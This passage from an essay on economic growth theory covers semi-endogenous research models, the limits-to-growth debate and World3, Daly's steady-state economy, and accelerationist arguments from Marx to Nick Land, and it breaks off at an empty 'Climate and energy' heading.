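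A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why proportional growth should be the benchmark. If each researcher added the same absolute amount to A every year, measured research productivity would halve whenever A doubled, even though each researcher was achieving as much as before. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal for chips, where β is 0.2 and each researcher adds more density every year than the year before, but a smaller percentage. It matters less for the economy as a whole, because with β at 3, the absolute amount that each researcher adds also falls, to a quarter of its previous level when A doubles.

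Alwyn Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, offered another explanation for why more research did not bring faster growth. A larger market supports more kinds of product, and each kind needs its own research to keep improving. The extra researchers are spread over more products, so each product may improve no faster than before. If this fully explained the pattern, research productivity within a single product line would hold steady. Bloom and colleagues therefore examined single lines in the United States and found that research productivity fell there too. Later work by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the same method to Germany and China and also found declines.

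In Jones's model, American growth stayed near 2% for so long, even as ideas got much harder to find, because research effort grew by more than 4% a year. With β at 3, this raises A by about 1.4% a year, and capital accumulation adds further growth. But research effort has grown much faster than the population, mostly because a larger share of people do research. That share cannot pass 100%, and once it stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. With population growth of 1%, A would then grow by a third of a per cent a year.

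In an abstract on the page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones concludes that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years and could slow markedly. Rising education and a better match between people and jobs have contributed to this growth, but those gains are temporary. He adds that China and India may have many talented people who never had the chance to become researchers, which could counter the slowdown.

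Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review arguments about automation in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and think that semi-endogenous models fit history fairly well. World output stopped accelerating in the mid-twentieth century, when population growth in middle- and high-income countries was slowing. The fastest long-run economic growth on record is also about as fast as the fastest population growth, around 3% a year. They add that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get. The slowdown is a single episode and may have had other causes.

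### Growing, constant and shrinking populations

People often take Jones's equation to mean that technology stops advancing when the population stops growing. What falls toward zero is the growth rate. With a constant number of researchers and an initial growth rate of g, the solution is

A(t) = A(0)·(1 + βgt)^(1/β)

For large t, A rises in proportion to t^(1/β), so it has no upper limit. Jones likewise argues that a constant population always produces some new ideas, so living standards rise without bound, but ever more slowly.

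If β is 3 and A starts out growing by 1% a year, A doubles in 233 years, doubles again after another 1,870, and takes about 15,000 more to double a third time. With β at 0.2, as in chips, and the same initial growth rate, the first three doublings take about 74, 85 and 98 years.

The table shows A for different numbers of researchers. In every column, A starts at 1 and at first grows by 1% a year. The last three columns use Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 3.

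| Year | Romer, constant | Jones, growing 1% a year | Jones, constant | Jones, shrinking 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.72 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 300 | 20.1 | 3.88 | 2.15 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | about 22,000 | 40.4 | 3.14 | 1.59 |
| In the long run | grows 1% a year | grows 0.33% a year | no ceiling, growth rate falls to zero | ceiling of 1.59 |

Only a shrinking population produces a ceiling. A research staff that shrinks by 1% a year will do as much work over all future years as today's staff would do in 100 years at its current size. The technology level, A, therefore never exceeds the level a constant staff would reach in year 100.

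Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, in which living standards stop rising while the population gradually vanishes. With slightly different values of λ and β, he puts the final level of income 60 to 90 per cent above today's. Romer's equation also gives a ceiling, at 2.7 times today's income, because its growth rate is proportional to the number of people, which is falling toward zero.

A falling population would also leave more machines for each remaining worker. In the Solow example, changing workforce growth from 1% to −1% raises output per worker from 2 to 2.45. This too is a one-time gain. It could continue indefinitely only if the population shrank faster than machines wore out, but Jones points out that populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year, while capital wears out at 3 to 5% or more.

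He treats the shrinking population as a real possibility. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to stay constant, and in 2019 the United Nations put the rate at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. When he lets people choose how many children to have, the outcome also depends on when society acts. Population and incomes can both keep growing if society adopts a policy that accounts for future people's ideas early enough, but if it waits too long, even the best policy from then on may lead to the Empty Planet.

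### The input that reinvestment cannot buy

In 1953, Solow and Paul Samuelson proved a theorem that seemed to guarantee balanced growth, but some versions of Solow's 1956 model have no balanced path. Solow explained in a footnote that the theorem assumed every good helps to produce every other good, whereas in the new model "capital cannot be used to produce labor".

Research has the same gap in its feedback loop. A richer economy can pay for more researchers, but it has to take them from other work, and it cannot manufacture more people. This is why the pace of growth depends on growth in the workforce in Solow's model and on growth in the number of researchers in Jones's.

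This dependence on people remains despite the measured fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues estimated how many more researchers an economy needs as it advances, in a period when it could get them only by hiring people. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, using these estimates and assuming only mildly diminishing returns to capital, growth would accelerate if reinvestment could produce both machines and substitutes for workers and researchers.

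## The view that a finite planet must end material growth

In Jones's model, a constant population can keep adding to its knowledge forever, but its supply of ore and the atmosphere's capacity to absorb smoke can't grow in the same way. Systems modellers, ecological economists and some physicists conclude that growth in the use of materials and energy must end whatever people invent. Many of them expect a decline rather than a gentle halt.

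### The argument from a hard bound

If a quantity x, such as the tonnes of steel in use, never falls and can never exceed some bound B, its future increases cannot add up to more than the current gap between x and B. The yearly increases must therefore shrink toward zero, and x must converge to a level no higher than B.

A constant growth rate g is possible under such a bound only for a while. Starting from x₀, x would reach B after

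ln(B/x₀)/g

years. At 3% a year, that is 230 years if the bound is a thousand times today's level, and 460 years if it is a million times today's level. Doubling the bound adds only 23 years. The arithmetic is similar for a stock that people use up. Ore that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use lasts about 114 years if use grows by 3% a year, and finding as much again adds about 23.

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) uses a French children's riddle to illustrate how suddenly exponential growth reaches a fixed limit. A water lily doubles in size every day and would cover a pond in 30 days. The owner decides to cut it back once it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29, one day before the pond would be full.

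The argument holds for any resource and any technology, but it gives no value for B. Gordon (1976), in *Limits to the growth debate*, called ultimate limits "incontrovertible" and imminent, stringent ones "unproven and unprovable". Research in physics has not established how close the limits are. Herbert, Giraud and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*, built a model in which the speed of natural regeneration caps output. They quote Krysiak, who had derived limits from the conservation of matter and energy and the law of entropy, as cautioning that his results do not imply that anyone will reach those limits in the foreseeable future.

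A limit on steel does not limit everything people value. In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy (2022) thinks that fixed physical resources would eventually stop the whole economy from growing, but expects innovation and quality improvements to continue.

The bound doesn't guarantee that x approaches a limit smoothly, either. Convergence followed from the assumption that x never falls. Without that assumption, x can rise past a level the planet can sustain and then drop.

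### Overshoot and delay

In the ordinary logistic equation, growth responds at once to the present level of x. Real signals take time. A chemical may seep through soil for years before it reaches a well, and a couple's decision to have fewer children affects the number of workers two decades later. If growth responds to the level of x as it was τ years ago, the equation becomes

dx/dt = kx(1 − x(t − τ)/K)

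When x reaches K, the bracket still contains an older, lower value, so x keeps rising for another τ years. How far it rises above K depends on how much it grows during one delay, and therefore on the product kτ.

To find out what happens near K, write x = K(1 + u), with u small. Then du/dt is approximately −k·u(t − τ). Trying u = e^(λt) gives λ = −k·e^(−λτ), or, with z = λτ,

−z·e^z = kτ

For real z, the left-hand side is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. If kτ is below 1/e, x approaches K smoothly from below. If kτ is higher, z is complex, so x swings around K. The swings die away if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57, and above that value x keeps cycling.

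With k at 0.03 and a delay of 20 years, kτ is 0.6. Starting from a tenth of K, x crosses K after about 120 years and peaks 3% above it 20 years later. It then dips less than half a per cent below K before settling.

With k at 0.7, x doubles about every year. Even with a delay of only five years, kτ is 3.5, and x climbs to about 12 times K before it crashes to less than a billionth of K. In the equation it then recovers and repeats the cycle about every 50 years, but a real population would be extinct. The shorter delay does more damage because x can grow 33-fold during it, compared with 1.8-fold in the other case. (The depth of this crash is no forecast for industry, since factories do not wear out nearly as fast as the equation makes x fall.)

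A short delay in negative feedback does not cause overshoot here if growth is slow, so Murphy's claim that any delay generically leads to overshoot is too strong. With a 20-year delay, x approaches K smoothly if it grows by less than about 1.8% a year. At 3% a year, the delay has to be under about 12 years. Models that leave out delay can be just as misleading in the other direction. The proof of smooth convergence in *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), for example, requires growth to respond instantly to waste, and the paper acknowledges that delays may destabilise the equilibrium.

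K stays constant in this equation, so x can always return to it. But overuse may lower K, as when farmers exhaust their soil or miners use up the rich ores. Then x falls to a lower level than it could once have sustained.

### World3

*The Limits to Growth*, a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated the years 1900 to 2100 with a computer model called World3. The researchers built World3 from a prototype by the engineer Jay Forrester. The Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people, sponsored the study.

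World3 has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, identify two main positive feedback loops. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More industrial capital produces more output, part of which goes into further capital. Limited farmland, resource depletion and pollution slow both loops, often after a delay. In the default settings, persistent pollution takes 20 years to cause harm, and people take 20 years to notice a change in life expectancy.

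In the standard run, which follows historical trends, industrial output grows until resources become hard to extract. Herrington (2021) explains in *Update to limits to growth* that industry must then put more and more of its capital into extraction, leaving less for farming, services and new factories. As a result, food and industrial output fall, and then population does.

Lowe's machine tools show how this can reverse a positive feedback loop. In the earlier example, tools that only made tools could add 20% to their stock each year, while 5% wore out. If mining takes up three-quarters of their time, they can make just enough new tools to replace those that wear out. If it takes up more, the stock shrinks.

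*The Limits to Growth* also reports a run of the World3 model with twice the initial resources. Industry grew for longer and produced more pollution, which the model treats as harmful to health and crops. Pollution caused the collapse instead. In *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (2024), Kümmel points out that pollution also caused collapse in a run with unlimited energy and materials.

Another run in *The Limits to Growth* separates the two loops. It holds population constant after 1975 by setting births equal to deaths, and leaves the rest of the standard run unchanged. Industrial capital still grows exponentially until resources run down, and the industrial system collapses. In this model, industrial reinvestment is enough to cause a collapse without population growth.

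According to Murphy, combining more resources, recycling, efficiency and strict pollution controls also failed to keep growth going. Only limits on industrial output, together with birth rates equal to death rates from 1975, prevented collapse. Growth predictably ended in every run, since the modellers had assumed bounds on land, resources or the absorption of pollution. It is more informative that output usually overshot and fell instead of levelling off.

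### Testing the scenarios

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) concluded that, if present trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline". Critics have often claimed that it predicted resources would run out by 1990. Herrington replies that every reversal in the books' graphs comes after 2000.

Graham Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with 30 and then 40 years of data, and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington repeated the comparison with the 2004 version of World3, using four scenarios and ten variables. She used official statistics where they existed and proxies elsewhere, such as carbon dioxide and plastic for pollution. A scenario could be the closest fit for a variable only if its value was within 20% of the data and its recent rate of change within 50%. If scenarios tied,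 she counted each of them as the closest fit.

Nebel and colleagues used a program that adjusted up to 35 of World3's parameters, one at a time, and kept the changes that brought the model closer to eight data series, most covering the last 50 years. For each scenario, the table gives the number of closest fits and the average error, weighted by data quality.

| Scenario | Outcome in the model | Closest fits, Herrington | Error, Nebel and colleagues |
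| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard run | collapse from resource depletion | 4 | 0.332 |
| Doubled resources | collapse from pollution | 6 | 0.347 |
| Comprehensive technology | decline from the rising cost of technology | 7 | – |
| Stabilised world | no collapse, because society limits births and output | 3 | – |
| Recalibrated model | collapse from resource depletion | – | 0.272 |

Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios both have growth stopping by about 2030, but only one ends in collapse. The gaps between the counts are also small, and she notes that the doubled-resources and technology scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so a good fit up to then is weak evidence of which path the world is on. Steadily rising data would also fit a simple extrapolation of past growth, which has no peak.

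The rates of change are more revealing, because growth in the scenarios had begun to stall or reverse. Herrington's figures imply that food per person was falling in all four scenarios over the last five years she compared, while the real supply was still rising slowly. In the standard run, industrial output per person had stalled or begun to fall, depending on the measure, but in reality it was still growing. Herrington cautions that percentage errors become large when a variable barely moves, as food did. That caution applies to the size of the errors, but the scenarios also had the direction of change wrong.

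An earlier baseline, from the 1992 version, was less accurate on food. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reports that it projected that food per person would peak in 1994 and fall by 40% over the next three decades. The world's food supply per person has instead risen since 1994.

The recalibrated model reduces the total error of the standard run by 18%, mostly by fitting industrial output, services and pollution better. The fit to food and resources becomes slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubles. Some of the new parameters are also hard to believe, which shows that the recalibration matches curves more than it measures real quantities. The delay before pollution does harm rises from 20 years to more than 110, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 0.75 to 1.02, although a share cannot exceed 1.

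Nebel and colleagues place the collapse between 2024 and 2030, but they warn against relying on the date. Resources and pollution, the two sectors that can trigger it, are the hardest to compare with data. They also expect people to reorganise the economy in a crisis, so they consider the model valid only while growth continues. They mention falls in education and human welfare since 2019 as possible signs of a turning point, but the pandemic began at about that time, and World3 cannot reproduce such events.

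No newer comparison has settled the matter. In a January 2026 blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, Berndt Warm used the recalibrated program to find out why a slump had not happened, and concluded that the program could offer only rough guidelines. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) records the same disagreement critics and supporters had in the 1970s. Small changes in World3's parameters can greatly alter its long-term path, but most runs still end in collapse.

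Jørgen Randers, one of the original authors, has moved toward a milder forecast. In 2012, using a different model, he expected consumption to stagnate around mid-century and then decline without collapsing. He also co-wrote *The Earth4All scenarios* (2025) with Stoknes, Collste and others. Nebel and colleagues note that the Earth4All work no longer focuses on sharp declines in the main variables. In its pessimistic scenario, climate damage and social tension gradually reduce wellbeing.

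### Prices, substitution and technical progress

Most economists object that World3 has no prices. As copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so manufacturers switch to aluminium and mining companies look for new deposits well before the copper runs out. Solow made this argument in 1973, and added that governments would respond to pollution by regulating and taxing it. In the delayed logistic equation, prices that rise before a resource becomes scarce shorten the delay, τ.

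Herrington replies that prices leave out much of the damage. She cites an estimate that puts fossil-fuel subsidies, including harm that users do not pay for, at 6.4% of world output. Nordhaus largely agrees about pollution. He thinks markets and new technology can keep shortages of owned resources from slowing growth much, but that nobody has shown that markets alone will protect the environment. Growth may then stop because waste overwhelms the planet, or because governments lack the will to make polluters pay even where the cost would be modest.

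His main complaint about World3 concerns technology. The relations between inputs and food, and between output and resource use, do not improve with time, and the 1992 version only shifted them once to match recent data. He proposed an ordinary growth model with the same constraints. Output depends on technology, labour, capital, land and resources, and he estimated that a 1% increase in each of the last four raises output by 0.6%, 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.1% respectively. Land is fixed, capital stays in proportion to output, and each year people use up a fraction μ of the remaining resources. If technology improves at a rate h and population grows at a rate n, income per person grows at

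(h − 0.2n − 0.1μ)/0.8

If population grows by 1% a year and resource use falls by 1% a year, technical progress of only 0.3% a year keeps income per person constant. With technical progress of 1% a year, income per person grows by almost 0.9% a year indefinitely.

This result requires people to produce ever more from each tonne of resources. In the last example, output per tonne doubles about every 24 years, so after 240 years it is about a thousand times as high as today. Kümmel quotes Solow as writing in 1974 that catastrophe is unavoidable if output per unit of resources has an upper limit not far above its present level. Nordhaus also considers the case where other inputs are poor substitutes for resources. In that case, the effect on output of a 1% change in the slowest-growing input rises toward 1%, so scarcity of that input increasingly limits growth.

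The World3 modellers reply that they did test rapid innovation. Herrington says that the comprehensive-technology scenario assumes technical progress of 4% a year, enough to cut pollution emissions by 48% between 2000 and 2040, and that declines still follow because technology becomes increasingly expensive. So the model does include innovation, but the result depends on how fast the costs rise, and forecasters have little evidence about technologies that nobody has developed yet.

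There is some evidence that society had already done better than the doubled-resources scenario. Herrington describes a 2015 recalibration by Pasqualino and colleagues, who found that the world had invested more in pollution control, food productivity and services than that scenario assumes. They did not run their recalibrated model into the future, so they could not tell whether the extra investment would prevent a collapse.

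### Daly's steady-state economy

Prices may prevent overshoot by signalling the limit earlier. The economist Herman Daly preferred to stop growth before it reached the limit. In *Steady-State Economics* (1977), he proposed holding the population and the stock of physical goods constant, at a level that is enough for a good life and that the environment can support for a long time. People would maintain these stocks with as little throughput as possible, where throughput is the flow of materials and energy from nature through the economy and back as waste.

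Daly took the idea of a steady-state economy from Mill's stationary state. Daly's version differs from Solow's steady state, in which output can grow forever at a constant rate. Knowledge and the quality of goods could still improve in Daly's economy, and he called this development rather than growth. If lathes last twice as long, for example, a workshop can keep the same number while using half as much steel for replacements.

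Daly also had an argument against growth that did not depend on the danger of collapse. As an economy expands into a finite environment, each addition to its output tends to be worth less to people, while the forests, fisheries and clean air that it displaces become more valuable. Beyond some size, further growth does more harm than good, and Daly called such growth uneconomic. His favourite example was fishing. When there are few boats, adding one increases the total catch, but once fish are scarce, a new boat mostly takes fish that the others would have caught. The best size for an economy is therefore smaller than the largest possible size, and people would have a reason to stop growing it even if they could approach the limit safely.

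To put this into practice, Daly suggested that governments auction a limited number of rights to extract resources. The limit would cap the economy's total use, and prices would determine who gets the resources. He also proposed limits on inequality, because a society that stops growing can no longer promise the poor a share of future growth. His most controversial suggestion was tradable licences to have children, an idea he borrowed from the economist Kenneth Boulding.

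Herbert and colleagues cite Tokugawa Japan as a rare society that deliberately slowed its economy to suit natural cycles. If demand for wood had grown faster than the trees, the islands would have lost their forests. Their own model is less strict than Daly's proposal because it permits moderate growth as long as the rate falls to zero in the long run.

Nordhaus thought deliberately halting growth would be far too expensive. The 1992 book on World3 described a stable world with industrial output of $350 per person, which it compared to the material comforts of Europe in 1990. Nordhaus pointed out that average income in the rich countries was about $20,000, and that a world on $350 could not afford to fight climate change or develop resource-saving technology. Dennis Meadows answered that the $350 referred to consumer goods at 1968 prices. By Nordhaus's calculation, that was equivalent to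 an income of about $1,900 in 1990, still less than a tenth of the rich countries' average.

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who had taught Daly, objected that even constant use of a finite stock eventually exhausts it. Daly later answered that people should use up non-renewable resources no faster than they develop renewable substitutes, harvest renewable resources no faster than these grow back, and emit waste no faster than the environment can absorb it. Each rule requires an estimate of the limiting rate. If a government overestimates how fast fish reproduce, its quotas will permit overfishing, and it may not find out until the catch declines.

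## The view that industrial capitalism escapes every equilibrium

Accelerationists doubt that anything can hold industrial capitalism in place for long, whereas Daly's proposals assume that a government can hold an economy at a chosen size. In their anthology *#Accelerate* (2014), Mackay and Avanessian describe accelerationism as the belief that the only radical response to capitalism is to speed up its uprooting tendencies, instead of protesting or waiting for it to collapse. The theorist Benjamin Noys coined the word in 2010 as a criticism.

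Vincent Lê complains in *The no-human future* (2026) that the word "accelerationism" now mostly brings to mind white-supremacist terrorists, who hope to provoke a collapse, and Silicon Valley investors, who expect markets and technology to solve every problem. The argument about growth is older than either use. Its main author is Nick Land, who taught philosophy at Warwick in the 1990s and later became a leading figure of the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" right. He drew on Marx and on two French writers of the 1970s.

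### Marx on limits and barriers

In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx considered the problem that a producer who keeps expanding must run out of buyers, which S-curve forecasters would recognise. Demand for grain, for example, is the number of consumers multiplied by what each of them needs, and any grain beyond that is useless.

Marx thought capitalists get past this by trading with more of the world and by creating new needs. Suppose productivity doubles, so a capital of 50 does the work that used to take 100. The other 50, along with the workers it employed, stands idle unless someone opens a new branch of production and finds people who want what it makes. In his account, this is why capitalists search the whole earth for useful materials and need the natural sciences to advance. He wrote that "every limit appears as a barrier to be overcome". In terms of the logistic equation,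 growth in output raises the ceiling.

"Limit" and "barrier" translate *Grenze* and *Schranke*, ordinary German words to which the philosopher Hegel had given special meanings, as Workers' Liberty's *Hegelian usages in Marx's Grundrisse* (2021) explains. An editor's note in the *Grundrisse* quotes Hegel's example of hunger. A hungry animal feels its hunger as something to get past, and it does get past it, by eating. (It will be hungry again by evening, which suits Marx's use of the idea rather well.)

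Marx immediately qualified the remark. He wrote that capitalists who treat every limit as a barrier get beyond it "ideally", but have not necessarily overcome it in reality. He argued that each solution brings the problem back, and that people will eventually recognise capital itself as the greatest barrier. The passage describes a series of crises that ends with capitalism giving way to something else, so it is not a claim that growth under capitalism has no end.

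### Deleuze and Guattari on limits that move

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari kept Marx's idea that capitalism continually moves its own barrier, but dropped his prediction that it would end. In a lecture of March 1972, *Anti-Oedipus I*, Deleuze describes a society in which everyday goods, prestige goods and rights over people, such as marriage, each circulate separately. Custom, which he calls a code, keeps them apart. Someone who gives away food gains prestige for it, but nobody treats the two as equal in value. Under capitalism, money relates almost everything to everything else, and the old codes weaken.

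Deterritorialization is a broader term for this loosening, in which people, goods or techniques become detached from the place, custom or purpose that used to hold them. One example is a peasant who leaves the village for a factory wage. Another is the blacksmith's skill, which older societies kept within a craft. Under capitalism, engineers built such skills into machines, as Maudslay did with the slide rest.

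Deleuze and Guattari applied this to Marx's argument that profit rates tend to fall as firms replace workers with machines, because in his theory only labour creates profit. If a firm has 100 in machinery, pays 100 in wages and makes a profit of 100, its rate of profit is 50%. With 300 in machinery and the same wages and profit, the rate is 25%. Deleuze and Guattari reply that this fall never reaches an end, because capitalism keeps reproducing whatever counteracts it. Firms exploit workers in poor countries more heavily than those at home. Advertising, government and armies absorb goods that would otherwise find no buyer. When unions make demands, the system adds a rule that accommodates them, and profits continue alongside wages. Deleuze and Guattari conclude that capitalism has no exterior limit. Its only limit is capital itself, which it never reaches because that limit keeps moving.

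Part of this argument is poor, because a quantity can have a limit that nobody can calculate. Even if the money that finances firms and the money that pays wages have no common measure, so that nobody can calculate the ratio between them, it doesn't follow that the fall has no end. The examples of moving limits are better evidence, but they only show that capitalism has got past its limits so far, and it may not always be able to.

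In the most famous passage of *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari ask what revolutionaries should do. They mention the economist Samir Amin's advice that poor countries withdraw from the world market, and wonder whether the answer might be to go further in the market's direction, to "accelerate the process". They qualify the suggestion with "perhaps", but later accelerationists mostly dropped the qualification.

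### Land's circuit

Land's *Teleoplexy* (2014) starts from saving. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk had argued that people produce more by taking a roundabout route. A farmer who wants water can drink from his hands at the spring, spend a day making a bucket, or spend several weeks laying a pipe that supplies his house constantly. While he works on the pipe, he gives up other things he could have made. Land sees capital accumulation as this kind of diversion from immediate consumption into better means of production, so he considers technology and economics hardly separable. Böhm-Bawerk thought that each further lengthening of the route usually adds less than the one before, which is closer to Solow's growth model than to explosive growth.

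Land describes the result as a circuit in which commerce and industry excite each other. He gives no equations, but a simple model shows what that implies. Let C be the volume of trade and I the capacity of industry. Industry makes goods to trade, trade pays for more industry, and each loses a fraction d of its size every year:

dC/dt = aI − dC

dI/dt = bC − dI

In the long run, commerce (C) and industry (I) both grow at the rate √(ab) − d, and the ratio of C to I settles at √(a/b). If a = 0.2, b = 0.05 and d = 0.05, both grow 5% a year and C ends up twice as large as I. If b then falls by three-quarters, because merchants spend their profits on country houses instead of factories, growth stops, even though commerce and industry still stimulate each other.

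When the circuit runs away, it settles into balanced growth, so Land's claim that industrial capitalism escapes every equilibrium can apply only to the quantities, not to their growth rate. Growth would speed up only if a or b rose as the circuit ran. Land expects something like this, because he thinks the circuit becomes more automatic and depends less on anything outside it.

Land also has a theory of why people think in terms of equilibrium. *Teleoplexy* lists the governor in engineering, the mature forest in ecology, the balance of power between states, and the central bank in economics. Each corrects a disturbance, so the disturbance must come first. Land argues that people start from the correction anyway because those who benefit from stability are already established and can say what they want. He calls this the "primacy of the secondary". On his view, equilibrium models describe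 only the stabilising half of a system, and whatever slows capitalism down is a compensating mechanism acting on it rather than part of its own tendency.

This is right about the order of events in Watt's governor. But the order does not show whether the acceleration or the correction is stronger, and a governor usually keeps the engine's speed under control. Some negative feedback, such as friction, is also part of the engine from the start rather than a correction that someone adds. A steam engine without its governor will speed up, but friction and the load then absorb more power, until they use all that the steam supplies. The engine then settles at a new speed, if it hasn't already flown apart.

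### Whether Land's process has an end

Land writes that the circuit's only purpose is itself, though he doesn't mean that it has intentions. *Teleoplexy* compares its direction to the apparent purposes that biologists find in organisms, which arise without anyone planning them. A process directed only at more of itself is never complete, so it seems to have no end.

Yet he also expects a "Techonomic Singularity" ("techonomic" combines "technological" and "economic"). Market prices would come to steer capital into machines that can automate, copy and improve themselves, leading to an intelligence explosion. Neon Vagabond's *Re-accelerationism* reproduces a blog post in which Land says that capitalism tends toward an "absolute limit". Matthew d'Ancona's *Nick Land the dark magus of AI* quotes a blunter line from 1994, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

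Amy Ireland (2017) reads the two claims as compatible, using Land's distinction between short-range and long-range runaway. In a short-range runaway, a quantity grows until it can't continue, as in loudspeaker feedback. In a long-range runaway, the system redesigns itself as it grows and eventually changes in kind. To humans the change looks like a collapse into something unknowable, but from outside it looks like something assembling itself. The singularity would then be a culminating event, like Good's last invention, that ends the human part of the story while the process continues.

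Deleuze's lecture suggests another way to reconcile them. He says that the flows of people, money and goods that capitalism releases do have an external limit, a state in which no rule would contain them. Capitalism keeps the flows from reaching it by setting internal limits and moving these outward. "No external limit" would then describe capitalism as long as it works, and Land's "absolute limit" would be where the flows would go if nothing held them back. But Deleuze says that capitalism itself holds them back, while Land has to attribute this to capitalism's opponents, which is a real departure from his source.

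Recent scholarship puts less emphasis on the growth curve. Lê argues that Land has always aimed to attack the idea that the universe revolves around people. In about 1988 Land expected a revolution against capitalism to do this, but by 1993 he thought capitalist technology would do it better, because a superintelligence would show how limited human minds are. On this reading, the singularity is mainly a prediction horizon, a point beyond which people cannot foresee events. *Teleoplexy* supports Lê's reading by saying that only the singularity itself could fully understand what is happening. A writer in the art magazine Spike leaves out the singularity and describes Land's runaway process as already under way in the gradual erosion of human intellect and labour protection.

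Ireland's reading seems the closest to *Teleoplexy*, which calls the singularity "quasi-final". But none of these readings gives a reason to think growth has no ceiling. Machines that had replaced people might multiply for a century and then run out of energy.

### Tendencies, brakes and evidence

Growth driven by positive feedback can still reach a ceiling, as the logistic equation shows, so Land needs a further argument to get from the circuit to endless growth. He is more cautious than his reputation suggests. *Teleoplexy* says that explosions last only in highly unusual cases, and predicts that modern societies will mostly be occupied with controlling an explosion. It also says that states, companies or research institutions might abort the singularity. In the post that Neon Vagabond reproduces, Land says that industrial capitalism has acquired an ever more finely balanced decelerator,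 which he blames on the left, and he asks whether the explosion has been trapped.

So he predicts runaway growth unless something stops it, and accepts that something might. Nordhaus and the World3 modellers could agree with that. The site's owner, who shares many accelerationist hopes, goes further, concluding that the brake is "shockingly effective" and is prevailing over industrial growth.

Land's distinctive claim, that the brake comes from outside the process, is hard to test. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year. That could reflect a tendency to grow by 5% and braking of 2%, or a tendency to grow by 50% and braking of 47%. Some such pair would fit any record of growth or decline. Land calls slumps "hunting", an engineers' term for a governor that overcorrects in one direction and then in the other.

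The claim can be tested only if someone measures the brake on growth separately from the slowdown it is supposed to explain. Economists can do this for taxes and licensing rules, which differ between countries and which governments sometimes repeal. The separation makes no sense for other brakes, such as the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. No regulator caused that difficulty, and it arose partly because researchers found the easier ideas first. If it counts as interference, so does everything else that slows growth, and the claim can't be tested.

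Land also distrusts the measurements. He points out in *Teleoplexy* that statistics may record a home computer or 3D printer as a consumer good, although its owner can use it to produce things. This is a fair point, but it also allows a defender of the theory to answer any measured slowdown by saying that the growth was not counted.

Land says accelerationism has to follow events closely enough to "confirm or disconfirm" the singularity. He accepts that he could be wrong, but he doesn't say what observation would show it. A defender could repair this by listing the brakes on growth in advance and predicting faster growth wherever people remove them. Alex Williams, writing in e-flux in 2013, reports that Land expected deregulation and privatisation to release new technology and break down old structures. Many rich countries deregulated and privatised a good deal from about 1980, but their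 income per person has generally grown more slowly since then than it did between 1950 and 1973. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because public spending did not shrink much as a share of output, and Land could answer that most of the brakes were still in place.

### Objections from the left

Noys objects that going faster does not lead out of capitalism. According to *A Marxist heresy?*, a review in *Radical Philosophy*, many critics see modern life as a "frenetic standstill", in which everything speeds up and nothing really changes, and accelerationists propose to escape it by speeding up even more. In *Malign Velocities*, Noys instead calls for people to disengage and build a politics that challenges the supposed pleasures of speed. *Anti-Oedipus* gives him some support, because it describes a limit that moves whenever capitalism approaches it, and such a limit leaves capitalism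 in place.

Noys's objection is serious for anyone who expects acceleration to free people, but it matters less for Land, who doesn't promise that. Land can reply that a feedback loop can run whether or not anyone enjoys it, and that Noys has given a reason to dislike the process, not to think it will stop. The process could slow if enough people disengaged, but Land already counts this sort of politics among the brakes.

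Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, asks whether accelerationism is still alive enough to be worth criticising. The magazine *The Paris End* (2026) agrees that the movement's left wing has died down, but finds that accelerationism as a whole has become more mainstream because of progress in artificial intelligence. These changes in popularity are not evidence for or against the argument itself.

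The left wing of accelerationism began with the *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), by Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek. They wanted technology to advance faster and thought that capitalism held it back, for example by directing it toward small improvements in consumer gadgets. In their view, the markets, companies and property rights that Land thinks help drive technology forward help to slow it down. Deleuze and Guattari had already described how this can happen. A firm adopts a new machine only when it will raise profits, so useful inventions often go unused long after engineers have them ready, and old equipment stays in service.

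Land replies that Srnicek and Williams artificially separated capitalism from technological acceleration. Anything that can sustain acceleration, he writes, will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This settles the dispute by definition, since the claim that capital accelerates technology could never be false. If a socialist government built better machines faster than any market did, its planning ministry would count as capital.

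He could give a better reply, one that historians and economists can check against the facts. Competing firms that fall behind in technology tend to lose money and close, whereas a ministry can keep a bad factory open for decades. So a market might delay some inventions and still produce more improvement overall than any alternative. Srnicek and Williams would still be partly right, because a system can improve technology faster than any before it and still waste much of what its engineers know.

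Williams made a different criticism in e-flux. He thought Land had a "hypnotizing belief" that capitalist speed alone would bring about a singularity, as if making the same things faster could produce something new. Ireland's distinction partly answers this, because a long-range runaway changes what it produces, as when machine tools were used to make more accurate machine tools. But she identifies a long-range runaway by its ability to sustain itself for a long time, which nobody can observe in advance.

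### Climate and energy

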